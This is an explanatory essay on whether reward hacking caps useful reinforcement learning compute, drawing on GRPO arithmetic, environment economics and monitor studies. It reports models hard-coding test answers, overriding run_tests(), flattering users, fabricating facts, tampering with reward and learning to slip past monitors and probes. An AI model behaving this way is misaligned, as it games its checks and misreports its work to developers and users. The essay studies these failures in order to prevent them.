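# Do reward exploits limit how much reinforcement learning compute is useful?

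## How graders steer reinforcement learning, and what a compute ceiling would be

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first teach a language model to predict text from web pages and books, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems, writing code or working through long jobs with software tools. This later stage requires tasks, computing power (compute) and a grader, meaning whatever scores the attempts, but no worked examples for the model to copy. Graders make mistakes, and models often learn to exploit these mistakes during training. Researchers disagree about how far the mistakes limit the amount of compute worth using.

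### From a task to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. At each step, the training system gives the policy a task, such as a competition maths question, and the policy produces a group of complete attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the system samples each one at random from the policy's probabilities. The grader scores each rollout. The system then compares each score with the rest of the group and adjusts the policy's weights to make better-than-average rollouts more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable.

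*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this comparison within a group under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a second large network to predict how well an attempt will score; GRPO does without it and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. If rollout *i* receives the score *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

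and the advantage sets both the direction and the strength of the push. For an idea of the scale, take DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained it for 10,400 steps with 32 questions a step and 16 rollouts a question, which comes to about 5.3 million graded attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reinforcement learning compute is the cost of generating such attempts, grading them and updating the policy, and a developer who scales it up pays for more steps, more rollouts per task or longer rollouts.

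### Environments and their graders

An environment consists of a setting, its tasks and its graders. For a maths question, the setting is little more than the question and its answer key. For agentic work, where the model takes many actions in a row, the setting may be a code repository or a copy of a website, along with the commands the model can run.

The simplest grader is a verifier, which returns pass or fail. Guo and colleagues used two: a program that compared the model's final answer with the reference answer, and a compiler that ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Training against such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier checks only what its designer thought to include. As Moya, Thornley and Lin point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), code can pass the available tests and still fail on inputs that the tests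 omit. In the crudest case, the code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no answer key. For these, a developer can train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and use its prediction as the score. The network learns to reward surface traits that tend to accompany good answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives length and agreement with the user as typical examples, so a policy can raise its score by padding its answers and flattering the user.

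The other option is a judge, a general language model that a developer prompts to grade, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Judges can fail in stranger ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a training run against a weak judge in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

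An exploit is a way to earn the grader's reward without doing the task. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. In agentic environments, a policy that can edit files can sometimes also earn reward by rewriting the tests that will grade it.

### Eight rollouts

Suppose the task is to write a function, and the verifier is a set of unit tests. Of eight rollouts, one solves the problem, two return hard-coded answers that pass the tests, and five fail. The three that pass score 1 and the five that fail score 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each passing rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing one gets about −0.77.

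The update treats the correct program and the two fakes identically, so two thirds of the upward push goes to the exploit. If a perfect grader had passed only the correct program, the mean would have been 0.125, the correct rollout's advantage about +2.65, and every other rollout's about −0.38, including the two fakes'. The verifier's mistake therefore turned a mild push against the exploit into a strong push towards it, and halved the push towards the correct program. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which gives +0.625 for the rollouts that passed and −0.375 for the rest, but the effect is essentially the same. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

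After enough such updates, the exploit appears in most rollouts. The step at which it becomes common is its onset. In a later group, seven rollouts might use the exploit while one makes an honest attempt that falls just short. The seven would get about +0.38 each and the honest attempt would get −2.65, so the strongest push in the group would be against the only rollout that tried to solve the problem.

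If all eight rollouts pass by cheating, all fail, or all solve the task honestly, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the compute used to produce them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards all-pass and all-fail groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, because all-pass groups grow more common as a run goes on. This is sensible for tasks the policy has mastered. But the filter relies on the grader's scores, so it also discards tasks on which all eight rollouts passed by cheating, and the policy gets no signal to unlearn the cheat.

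A grader that passes almost every response can stall a run very early. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. One of their graders checked only whether the model named the right decision and ignored its reasons. Almost from the start, nearly every rollout passed, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. By the end, the explanations were about as good as they had been at the start.

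### When the score parts from its target

Training pushes up the proxy reward, which is the score that a grader gives. The developer wants the true reward, which is the score that a perfect grader would give. Early in a run the two usually rise together, since doing the task better is a good way to score. Harder optimization can make them diverge. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the best-known example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track,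 but it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and they use the same term for the resulting pattern in the data, where the proxy reward climbs while the true reward stalls or falls.

Anyone watching the boat could see what had gone wrong, but a language-model run is harder to check because it has millions of rollouts, some many pages long. The most convenient summary is the training curve, which plots average proxy reward against training steps. With a pass-or-fail grader, the curve shows the share of rollouts the grader accepts. Call this share *p*, and let *q* be the fraction of accepted rollouts that are exploits. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the true reward is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose *p* rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over a run while *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The curve rises by half, but the true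 reward falls from 0.36 to 0.30.

Moya and colleagues prove that closer study of the same data would not help. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives identical scores in both, so training runs identically and leaves identical records, and no monitor that uses only the record can tell the cases apart. The proof assumes that nothing except the grader carries information about correctness. An engineer who opens a few rollouts and recognises a hard-coded answer is using outside knowledge. Moya and colleagues propose audits that use such knowledge to establish whether accepted responses are correct.

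In practice, that means running a second, better measurement alongside the first. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) plots the reward model's score climbing while the policy's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, get worse. Arunkumar and colleagues had a more exact second measurement, because a program can compute which reasons matter in their setting. When a grader rewarded the model for citing enough facts to settle a decision, the model learned to cite too many. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score instead reached 0.871 on average.

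Few developers have an exact score, so *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines two workable measures. The first is the exploit rate, which is the share of sampled outputs that are wrong but earn reward. The second is the gap between average reward and the pass rate under a stricter verifier, which is still an imperfect proxy. Gupta and Joshi add that developers should measure the grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, because a grader that did well on early outputs may do badly on what the policy has since learned to write.

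### Four meanings of a ceiling

"A ceiling on useful compute" can mean four outcomes that call for different evidence and responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced three of these outcomes on simple arithmetic tasks by deliberately adding errors to a verifier.

In the most damaging case, the true reward peaks and then falls, so more compute makes the model worse. Training past the peak is called overoptimization, and the fall is called a collapse. With learned graders, this pattern is regular enough that researchers have fitted a law to it. To see a peak, a developer has to measure the true reward at many points in the run and keep training past the best one, because a run that stops early shows no decline. Keeping the best saved version of the model limits the damage but doesn't raise the peak. To reduce this risk in the last stage of training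 DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's developers used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more could lead to reward hacking.

In a plateau, the true reward climbs, then levels off below the value that a perfect grader would have produced, and more compute doesn't raise it. The comparison with a perfect grader matters because, with the model and training data fixed, every run approaches some performance limit, called its asymptote, however long training lasts. A flat curve by itself could mean that exploits have stopped the model from improving at the tasks, that the model is too small, or that the tasks have become too easy. Showing that the grader is responsible requires a second run with the same model, tasks and compute but a better grader. That second run is cheap for arithmetic problems but very expensive for large agentic training.

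Exploits may also waste compute without stopping progress. The true reward keeps rising, and may even end at the level it would have reached without them, but each point of improvement takes more compute. The relevant measures are the share of groups with zero advantage, the share of reinforced rollouts that are exploits, and above all the compute needed to reach a given true reward under the existing grader and under a better one. Plotting progress against training steps can hide the waste. A system that discards all-pass groups generates extra rollouts to fill each batch, so two steps that look alike on the chart may use very different amounts of compute. This waste sets no fixed limit on ability, but it becomes a ceiling when the next improvement costs more than it is worth to the developer.

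Finally, the model may keep getting more capable while becoming too dishonest to release. Wang and colleagues review evidence that shortcuts learned in training can spread into deception and the gaming of oversight. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacking in production training generalised into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. The training curve and an honest measure of skill could both be rising, so neither would reveal the problem. To detect it, a developer has to test successive versions from the same run on tasks that differ from the training tasks and give the model a chance to cheat or misreport its own work. To show that exploits caused the dishonesty, the developer would also need a model trained without them for comparison. Even with these results, the ceiling would depend on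 how much dishonesty the developer will accept in a product.

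## The view that robust environments and graders are now the main limit

Developers can rent more chips for reinforcement learning, but good tasks are harder to get because each one needs a working environment, a suitable level of difficulty and a grader that the policy can't exploit. Many people who build and buy environments think the supply of such tasks now limits how much training is worth running. They worry mainly about waste, because a long run on poor tasks costs as much as one on good tasks and teaches the model less.

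The fullest account of this view comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. The respondents included people at start-ups that sell environments, at the largest AI developers, and at newer developers known as neolabs. Barber and Denain concluded that making environments and tasks had become "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", and that developers who add compute without good tasks risk wasting much of it.

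### Why graders take many rounds

The interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A neolab researcher called robustness "the minimum" and gave two examples of how an environment can lack it. The model may look up a published solution, or search a code repository for later versions that already contain the fix. Robustness was still the top concern even though Barber and Denain note that models had become less inclined to hack over the previous year.

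The founder of a company that builds environments said that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking." Part of the reason is that designers can block only the shortcuts they think of. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Kourabi (2025) observe that engineers often discover a bug in an environment only after the model has found it. They expect this problem to be worse for language models than for robots, because a model that can write any text and run any command has far more ways to go wrong. They say an environment should therefore be faithful to the real task and "impossible to exploit", which they admit is extremely difficult. One of their suggestions is to use compute for the environment itself, with tens or hundreds of processors simulating a single realistic world.

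Some exploits appear only once training begins, so *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) recommends small training runs during environment design. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for building environments and training models in them. He suggests that the designer train one model in one environment and look at how its behaviour changes. Average reward isn't enough for this, so the designer also records which tools the model calls and how a judge answers specific questions about the rollouts. The designer then revises the environment and repeats the process. Every round takes compute and expert attention, and a clean result rules out only the exploits that a small run could reveal.

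An expert can make one task fairly robust with enough rounds, but developers need tens of thousands of tasks, and at that scale the difficulty is managing the people who make them. "Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck that people see," another founder told Barber and Denain, adding that finding experts is easier than supervising them and checking their work. A neolab researcher, speaking as a buyer, said that good supervisors are scarce and that contractors may quietly have a language model do the job. One founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality held back the company's revenue.

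### What a poor task costs

Most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard fell between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few especially complex software tasks cost about $20,000. The environment can cost much more than the task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack costs around $300,000. These sums look smaller when compared with what a developer spends on compute to train with each task.

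Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made that estimate in August 2025. They were writing for Mechanize, a start-up that develops simulated work environments and training data, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. They began with the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output from the model Grok 4 (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). Chips that generate training rollouts could serve paying customers instead, so the price represents what the developer gives up. As for length, they put a typical rollout on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, at 20,000 tokens. Rollouts on the newest training tasks already averaged about 100,000, and lengths were growing fivefold a year, which suggested 500,000 a year later. The rest is multiplication:

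500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per task per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

Erdil and colleagues consider five runs a conservative guess at how often a developer reuses a task. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs, which fits their advice at the time not to spend much less than about $500 on a task.

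They infer from this that spending on tasks should rise with spending on compute. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a developer pays $100 for a task and then spends $2,400 on compute to train with it, or $2,500 in all. A better task at $600 would raise the total to $3,000, an increase of 20%, so it pays for itself if the model learns over 20% more from it. If the compute had cost only $96, the same upgrade would have more than tripled the total. Longer rollouts use more compute per task, so they strengthen the case for carefully made tasks. But the claim that the two kinds of spending should grow in proportion also depends on how much better a $600 task is than a $100 one, which this calculation doesn't measure.

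Some of the inputs are probably too high. The price of Grok 4 is a fair measure of cost only if the developer could have sold the capacity, and Patel and Kourabi report that at least one lab generates training data on chips that would otherwise be idle. Erdil and colleagues say they took their figure of 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues reported 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Using 16 would cut the lifetime cost to $600. For hard tasks 64 is more realistic, since several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay on whether better environments will speed up AI progress, puts the compute for one hard software task at $10 to $1,000 before any reuse. Under most of these estimates, a task priced at $100 is still a small part of the total cost.

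Erdil and colleagues also predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. Roughly halfway through that year, the usual range Barber and Denain reported stopped at $2,000. Developers were paying well over $100 per task, but typically less than predicted. The prediction remains unconfirmed without comparable prices from the second half of 2026. Price is also a poor guide to quality. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a shared one, so a task that costs $2,000 under an exclusive contract might cost $400 or $500 under a shared one.

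The same essay predicted a move away from tasks that software generates in bulk, but some evidence points the other way. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and they expect that other developers run similar automated pipelines.

### Supply, vetting and the market

Kourabi and Patel's second analysis for SemiAnalysis is mainly about the scarcity of tasks. Developers could take the text for earlier stages of training from the internet, but no comparable stock of tasks exists for reinforcement learning, so people have to build most of them from scratch. By January 2026 more than 35 companies had formed to sell environments, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. Demand rose quickly. In February an executive at Scale AI, a large data supplier, said that over half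 of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Their best illustration of how few candidates become usable tasks is SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding problems. SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and kept 21,336, or just under 5%. Each remaining task had at least one test that failed on the old code and passed with the real fix, and the fix could not break any test that had passed before. This procedure shows that the task has a solution and that its tests can distinguish the broken code from the repaired code. It doesn't run the tests on fake solutions, so a task can pass every stage and still reward hard-coded answers.

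The structure of the market makes such flaws harder to find. Most of the sellers that Kourabi and Patel describe are young companies with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. According to Barber and Denain, sellers often don't know how a customer uses their product. If an exploit appears only during training, the buyer has the rollouts that reveal it, but the seller, who knows the environment best, may never see them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported in 2026 that developers can waste time and money on what it called "RL slop". Chinese developers have reportedly responded by buying the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, assuming that those companies had already found the good ones. ChinaTalk also points out that an environment loses value as models improve. Sellers therefore gain by selling early and widely, which leaves little time for repeated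 testing.

Much of this testimony comes from sellers of environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) carries particular weight because Anthropic buys and builds environments but has no need to persuade anyone to buy them. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments and a person had to rule on each flag, but exploits and configuration errors began to appear faster than staff could repair or remove them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some earlier flags, which left flawed environments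 in use.

This is good evidence that vetting can limit the supply of environments at a leading developer, but weaker evidence of a limit on useful compute. The 10% combines reward hacking with broken tasks and configuration errors, and Anthropic doesn't report how much compute these environments used or how much more capable its models would have been without them. Capability was also not the only reason for the freeze. Anthropic had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which it avoids because it worries this could teach models to hide what they think.

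### When models build the next tasks

Developers increasingly use models to build and check environments, which could pass exploits from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model has learned to write code that passes the tests whether or not it solves the problem. If its developer has it write new tasks and keeps those that pass an automatic validation, the model may likewise produce tasks that pass the validation but have loose graders. If it also reviews rollouts, it may accept the kinds of shortcuts it takes itself. A new model trained on these tasks would learn the shortcuts more thoroughly and help build the next round of tasks. Small exploits would then grow over several generations while the developer's checks became worse at catching them.

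Parts of this loop already exist. Brown describes a method in which one model writes a question and answer from a document, other models confirm that the document supports the answer, and the trainee must then find the evidence by searching. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a pipeline in which a language model inserts bugs into working software to create repair tasks. They also describe a company that wants models to write grading rubrics. Exploits can reach later models more directly, too. Barber and Denain, as well as Kourabi and Patel, report that developers save rollouts that earned high reward and use them as examples when they train later models. If a rollout earned its reward by cheating and nobody noticed, the later model learns the cheat by imitation, without having to discover it.

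Anthropic's results lend some support to the idea that the habit of exploiting rewards spreads. Deliberately training a large model on 80 environments known to be exploitable led it to tamper with its own reward in simulations. Such a model would be a poor choice to write graders, though Anthropic did not test it in that role.

There are also reasons to expect the loop to correct itself. Brown finds that judges can often recognise exploits that people consider obvious in hindsight, so a model may be better at catching a cheat in a finished rollout than at avoiding it during one. Many of his methods hide part of something that already exists, such as a completed pull request, so the right answer comes from the original and not from the model that prepared the task. In Anthropic's review, automated monitors raised some correct alarms that human reviewers dismissed.

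One of Brown's examples shows how little direct evidence there is. He presented a system called General Agent as a loop in which models generate tasks, attempt them and select the useful ones for training. In the published version, the developers created a fixed set of tasks in advance and left the continuing loop for later. The improvements on outside benchmarks came from training on example solutions. For the reinforcement learning experiment, the developers reported only training reward, which exploits can also raise. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to trace a known exploit from one model, through the tasks that model built, to its successor.

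### Four ways to waste the same compute

When practitioners call a task poor, they may mean that it is exploitable, too easy, too hard or too similar to other tasks. All four flaws waste compute, but a more robust grader fixes only exploitability.

| Flaw | What happens in training | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts exploits | Scores rise, partly through cheating | A stricter grader |
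| The task is too easy | Nearly every rollout passes honestly | Harder tasks |
| The task is too hard or impossible | Nearly every rollout fails | Easier tasks, or a person who can show that a solution exists |
| The tasks are too alike | Scores rise, but other work hardly improves | More varied tasks |

Tasks that are too hard can waste a great deal of money even if the grader never makes a mistake. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of its attempts at a task, and a short calculation shows why. In a group of 64 independent rollouts that each succeed with probability *p*, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. This is about 73% for *p* = 2%, but only about 6% for *p* = 0.1%, so about 94% of groups in the second case contain only failures and provide no learning signal. At $480 per group, the developer pays about $660 for each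 group with a learning signal in the first case and about $7,700 in the second.

The flaws can also combine. Suppose that the policy solves a task honestly in 0.1% of rollouts and finds an exploit in 2%. About 20 of every 21 passing rollouts are then exploits, and the model learns to cheat. If the developer repairs the grader, cheating no longer earns reward, but the task again produces a signal in only 6% of groups, so it still isn't useful for training. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that environments open to cheating, and environments that are impossible to solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

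Pass rates also can't always distinguish a task the model has mastered from one it has learned to exploit. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. Like the filter in *DAPO*, this rule treats both cases the same way, so the developer may record an exploit as a success.

Few of the claims about bottlenecks make these distinctions. Barber and Denain's interviewees discuss exploits, difficulty and variety separately, but the founder who spoke of the "number one bottleneck" meant quality in general. Erdil and colleagues define poor tasks as narrow and uninformative, and their essay doesn't mention reward hacking. ChinaTalk attributes an environment's value to varied data, well-chosen tasks and the right difficulty for the model. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, wrote in October 2026 that making environments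 realistic, accurate and scalable at once is "the hard part of scaling RL", a description that covers several problems. Patel and Kourabi single out reward hacking and report that every lab treats it as a top priority, but they also call infrastructure another big bottleneck, including the difficulty of keeping many copies of an environment running at the same time.

Mechanize, Scale AI and the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed sell environments or training data, and Prime Intellect offers the tools for making and using environments. All of them benefit if developers believe that better environments are the best use of additional money. Their statements still have some value as evidence, since they see many environments fail, and the neolab researchers, who are potential customers, made the same complaints about hacking and quality control. But sellers have little reason to work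 out whether their customers' money would do more good elsewhere.

A shortage of good tasks also need not halt progress. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* accepts that environment quality matters a lot, but argues that companies were already acquiring better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so the observed pace of progress already includes that improvement. The essay uses this to argue against a sudden jump once good environments arrive, but the same reasoning applies equally against a sudden stop. Developers have a commercial reason to fix exploits and have been easing the shortage from year to year. It would become a hard limit only if vetting fell so far behind that there were no sound tasks left to spend extra compute on.

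## The view that exploits are a cost developers can pay down

When a model learns to cheat, the training run spends compute on reinforcing a trick, and customers later receive code that passes its tests without working. Both outcomes hurt the developer, so some observers conclude that developers will repair exploits without outside pressure, and that training can keep improving the model after each repair. If they are right, exploits make reinforcement learning more expensive but don't set a point beyond which more compute is useless.

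The 2025 forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* gives a short version of this argument when discussing whether safety researchers outside the companies should work on reward hacking. On balance it favours outside work, mainly because a company in a hurry might settle for a quick fix. The case against is that companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of reward hacking, because it makes their models less usable and is one of the bottlenecks slowing the growth of reinforcement learning. They may therefore solve the problem alone. If they can't, outsiders who solve it for them could speed up AI progress as well as improve safety.

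NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that developers describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking during training and to reduce it in released models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic reports significant effort of this kind but says the industry has no general solution.

Developers have the strongest incentive to fix an exploit when customers can see the damage. The 2025 post describes a test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a program. The model made the program seven times faster, found that further changes broke some tests, and wrote the expected values into the code so that the tests would pass. An engineer who relied on that program would soon have reason to complain. Users may never complain about a model that flatters them, so its developer has much less commercial reason to fix the problem.

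A developer also can't fix an exploit it hasn't noticed, even if it wants to. The same post describes an agent that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built to make programs for graphics chips run faster. The test ran a reference program before the agent's version, and one of the agent's programs reused the memory where the reference program had left the answer. Sakana had every reason to want working code, but it released the results without noticing the exploit, which independent researchers later found.

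### Repairing a run that has started to cheat

A developer can treat an exploit as a fault in the run, much as an engineer treats a crash. Moya and colleagues proved that the grader's scores can't reveal its false positives, so the developer needs a separate signal of hacking. That signal could come from a stricter set of hidden tests, a judge that reads a sample of the rollouts, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The developer plots the signal during training and regularly saves a copy of the model.

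When the signal starts to rise, the developer stops the run and looks up the tasks in the batches where it rose. The most suspicious tasks are those the policy had been failing and now suddenly passes. Reading a few rollouts from these tasks usually reveals the trick. The developer repairs the tasks, searches the rest of the collection for the same flaw, and builds a detector for the trick in case it turns up elsewhere. The developer then resumes training on the repaired tasks from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common. When another exploit appears, the developer repeats these steps.

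The cost depends mostly on how quickly the signal reveals an exploit. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1,000 steps, an exploit takes hold at step 400, the signal reveals it at step 450, and the last clean copy was saved at step 390. The repair discards 60 steps, or 6% of the planned compute, and takes engineers' time. Ten such repairs would add 60% to the compute for the run, which a developer might accept for a much better model. But if exploits are hard to spot and each repair discards 300 steps, three repairs nearly double the compute. The cost of exploits falls over time only if later exploits are rarer than earlier ones, or at least no harder to find.

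Detecting cheating and rewinding the run has an important advantage over penalising the model for suspicious behaviour. The detection signal never enters the reward, so training doesn't directly push the policy towards behaviour that escapes detection. Some selection remains, because the developer rewinds runs where cheating is detected and continues runs where it isn't. A few restarts select far more weakly than a penalty on millions of rollouts, but the effect would grow if the developer restarted often and always relied on the same signal.

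Finding flaws may also get easier as models improve. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines past cases of reward hacking in tests of AI agents and sorts the flaws into eight recurring patterns. It also introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search a test for exploits before anyone relies on its results. If flaws in training environments recur too, a developer who understands one can remove many before the run starts. However, BenchJack audits tests of finished models, and a training run gives the policy far more attempts to find an exploit the audit missed.

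### Penalising or discarding suspicious rollouts

Repairing tasks takes time, so a developer may prefer to leave a flawed task in the run and deal with individual rollouts instead. A monitor, such as a judge or a probe, flags rollouts that look like exploits. The developer can then subtract a penalty from their reward or discard them before the update.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests both methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the main environment, the model solves programming puzzles, earning 3 points if its code passes the tests and 0.5 if it compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer, but not that the model can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

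An earlier benchmark, from 2025, used the same environment with three runs for each method. Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of responses. Without a monitor, it discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps and was cheating on 79% of test problems by the end of a 200-step run. The researchers then added a perfect monitor, which they could build because they had the real tests. Penalising flagged rollouts kept cheating at about 0%, and discarding them kept it at 0.9%. In both cases the model ended up solving more problems than a model trained without the loophole, so perfect detection was enough to keep the exploit from reducing performance in this small setting.

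Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers also flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random. Less accurate monitors generally left the model with less coding ability, and the errors affected the two methods differently. Discarding a caught exploit denies the model a reward for it but doesn't discourage it. Discarding also shrinks the batch. In one run the monitor threw out more than half of the rollouts, and exploits it had missed came to dominate the rest. A penalty does discourage cheating, but a false alarm then penalizes honest code, and because GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, the penalty applies to the good parts too. Cheating exceeded 20% in four discarding runs and one penalty run, but discarding preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding ability at equal monitor accuracy.

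Wong and colleagues explain the effect of penalties by comparing average rewards. An unflagged exploit earns 3.5 points, and the penalty is 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, cheating earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 before penalties. The monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, which brings the average down to

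1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore earn more, and training favours them. The same sums work for a monitor of any accuracy *a* and any rate *s* at which honest attempts succeed. Honest work earns more on average when

*a* > 1 − *s*/2

If the model's honest success rate on a task is 35%, the monitor must be right at least 82.5% of the time. At 10% it must be right at least 95% of the time, and on tasks the model never solves honestly, it must always be right. These thresholds apply only to this set of rewards, and a bigger penalty would change them. But they show why a monitor that works well on ordinary tasks can fail on the hardest ones, which are the tasks a developer most wants to add as the model improves.

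Task difficulty affects cheating even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared a set of puzzles that the model initially solved 20% of the time with an easier set that it solved 49% of the time. Every run on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. GRPO's formula may explain why. In a group of 16 rollouts, a single exploit gets an advantage of +3.87 if all 15 honest attempts fail, but only +0.88 if eight of them succeed. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier puzzles seem to have prevented some cheating rather than just delaying it.

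### Monitors that don't know the exploit

Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and their results for realistic monitors are much less encouraging than the earlier ones. They penalised rollouts flagged by a judge given a general description of reward hacking, or by a probe trained on examples from other settings. In most runs, the model still ended up cheating. Its coding ability finished only slightly above its starting point with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, while a model trained without the loophole did far better.

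In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, a probe that was right only about 80% of the time had prevented cheating in all three penalty runs. That probe had learned from examples of the same exploit. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on rollouts from three runs that had already gone wrong, it too suppressed the cheating, including in new runs. The runs in the later study were also twice as long, which gave the model more time to find a way past a weak monitor. Together the results support the repair loop more than a general-purpose monitor, because developers can do a lot about an exploit, but only after they have seen it.

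A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors that erred at random and were 90% or 70% accurate. These did as well as or better than realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors follow no pattern, so the model cannot learn from them. Real monitors err in consistent ways, and some models learned to satisfy the monitor while still using the exploit. Judges that had seemed equally accurate before training also produced different results. Models trained under GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B.

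Harsher penalties suppressed cheating more reliably, but with the harshest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated and the model produced almost only wrong answers. The hacking rate in those runs was low, so that measure alone would have made them look successful.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons in two other environments. They lowered the threshold for raising a flag, added easier problems, and replaced the judge with a stronger one. With probes, they discarded flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, which gave the model less opportunity to learn the probe's weaknesses. In a medical environment, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved judge cut the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points, to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The improved probe reduced hacking by nearly as much,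 but performance fell by 1.2 points.

The other environment rewarded detailed biographies, so the model learned to invent facts. The improved judge cut the hacking rate there by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the exploits in its training data but caught only about 30% of those that emerged in the run.

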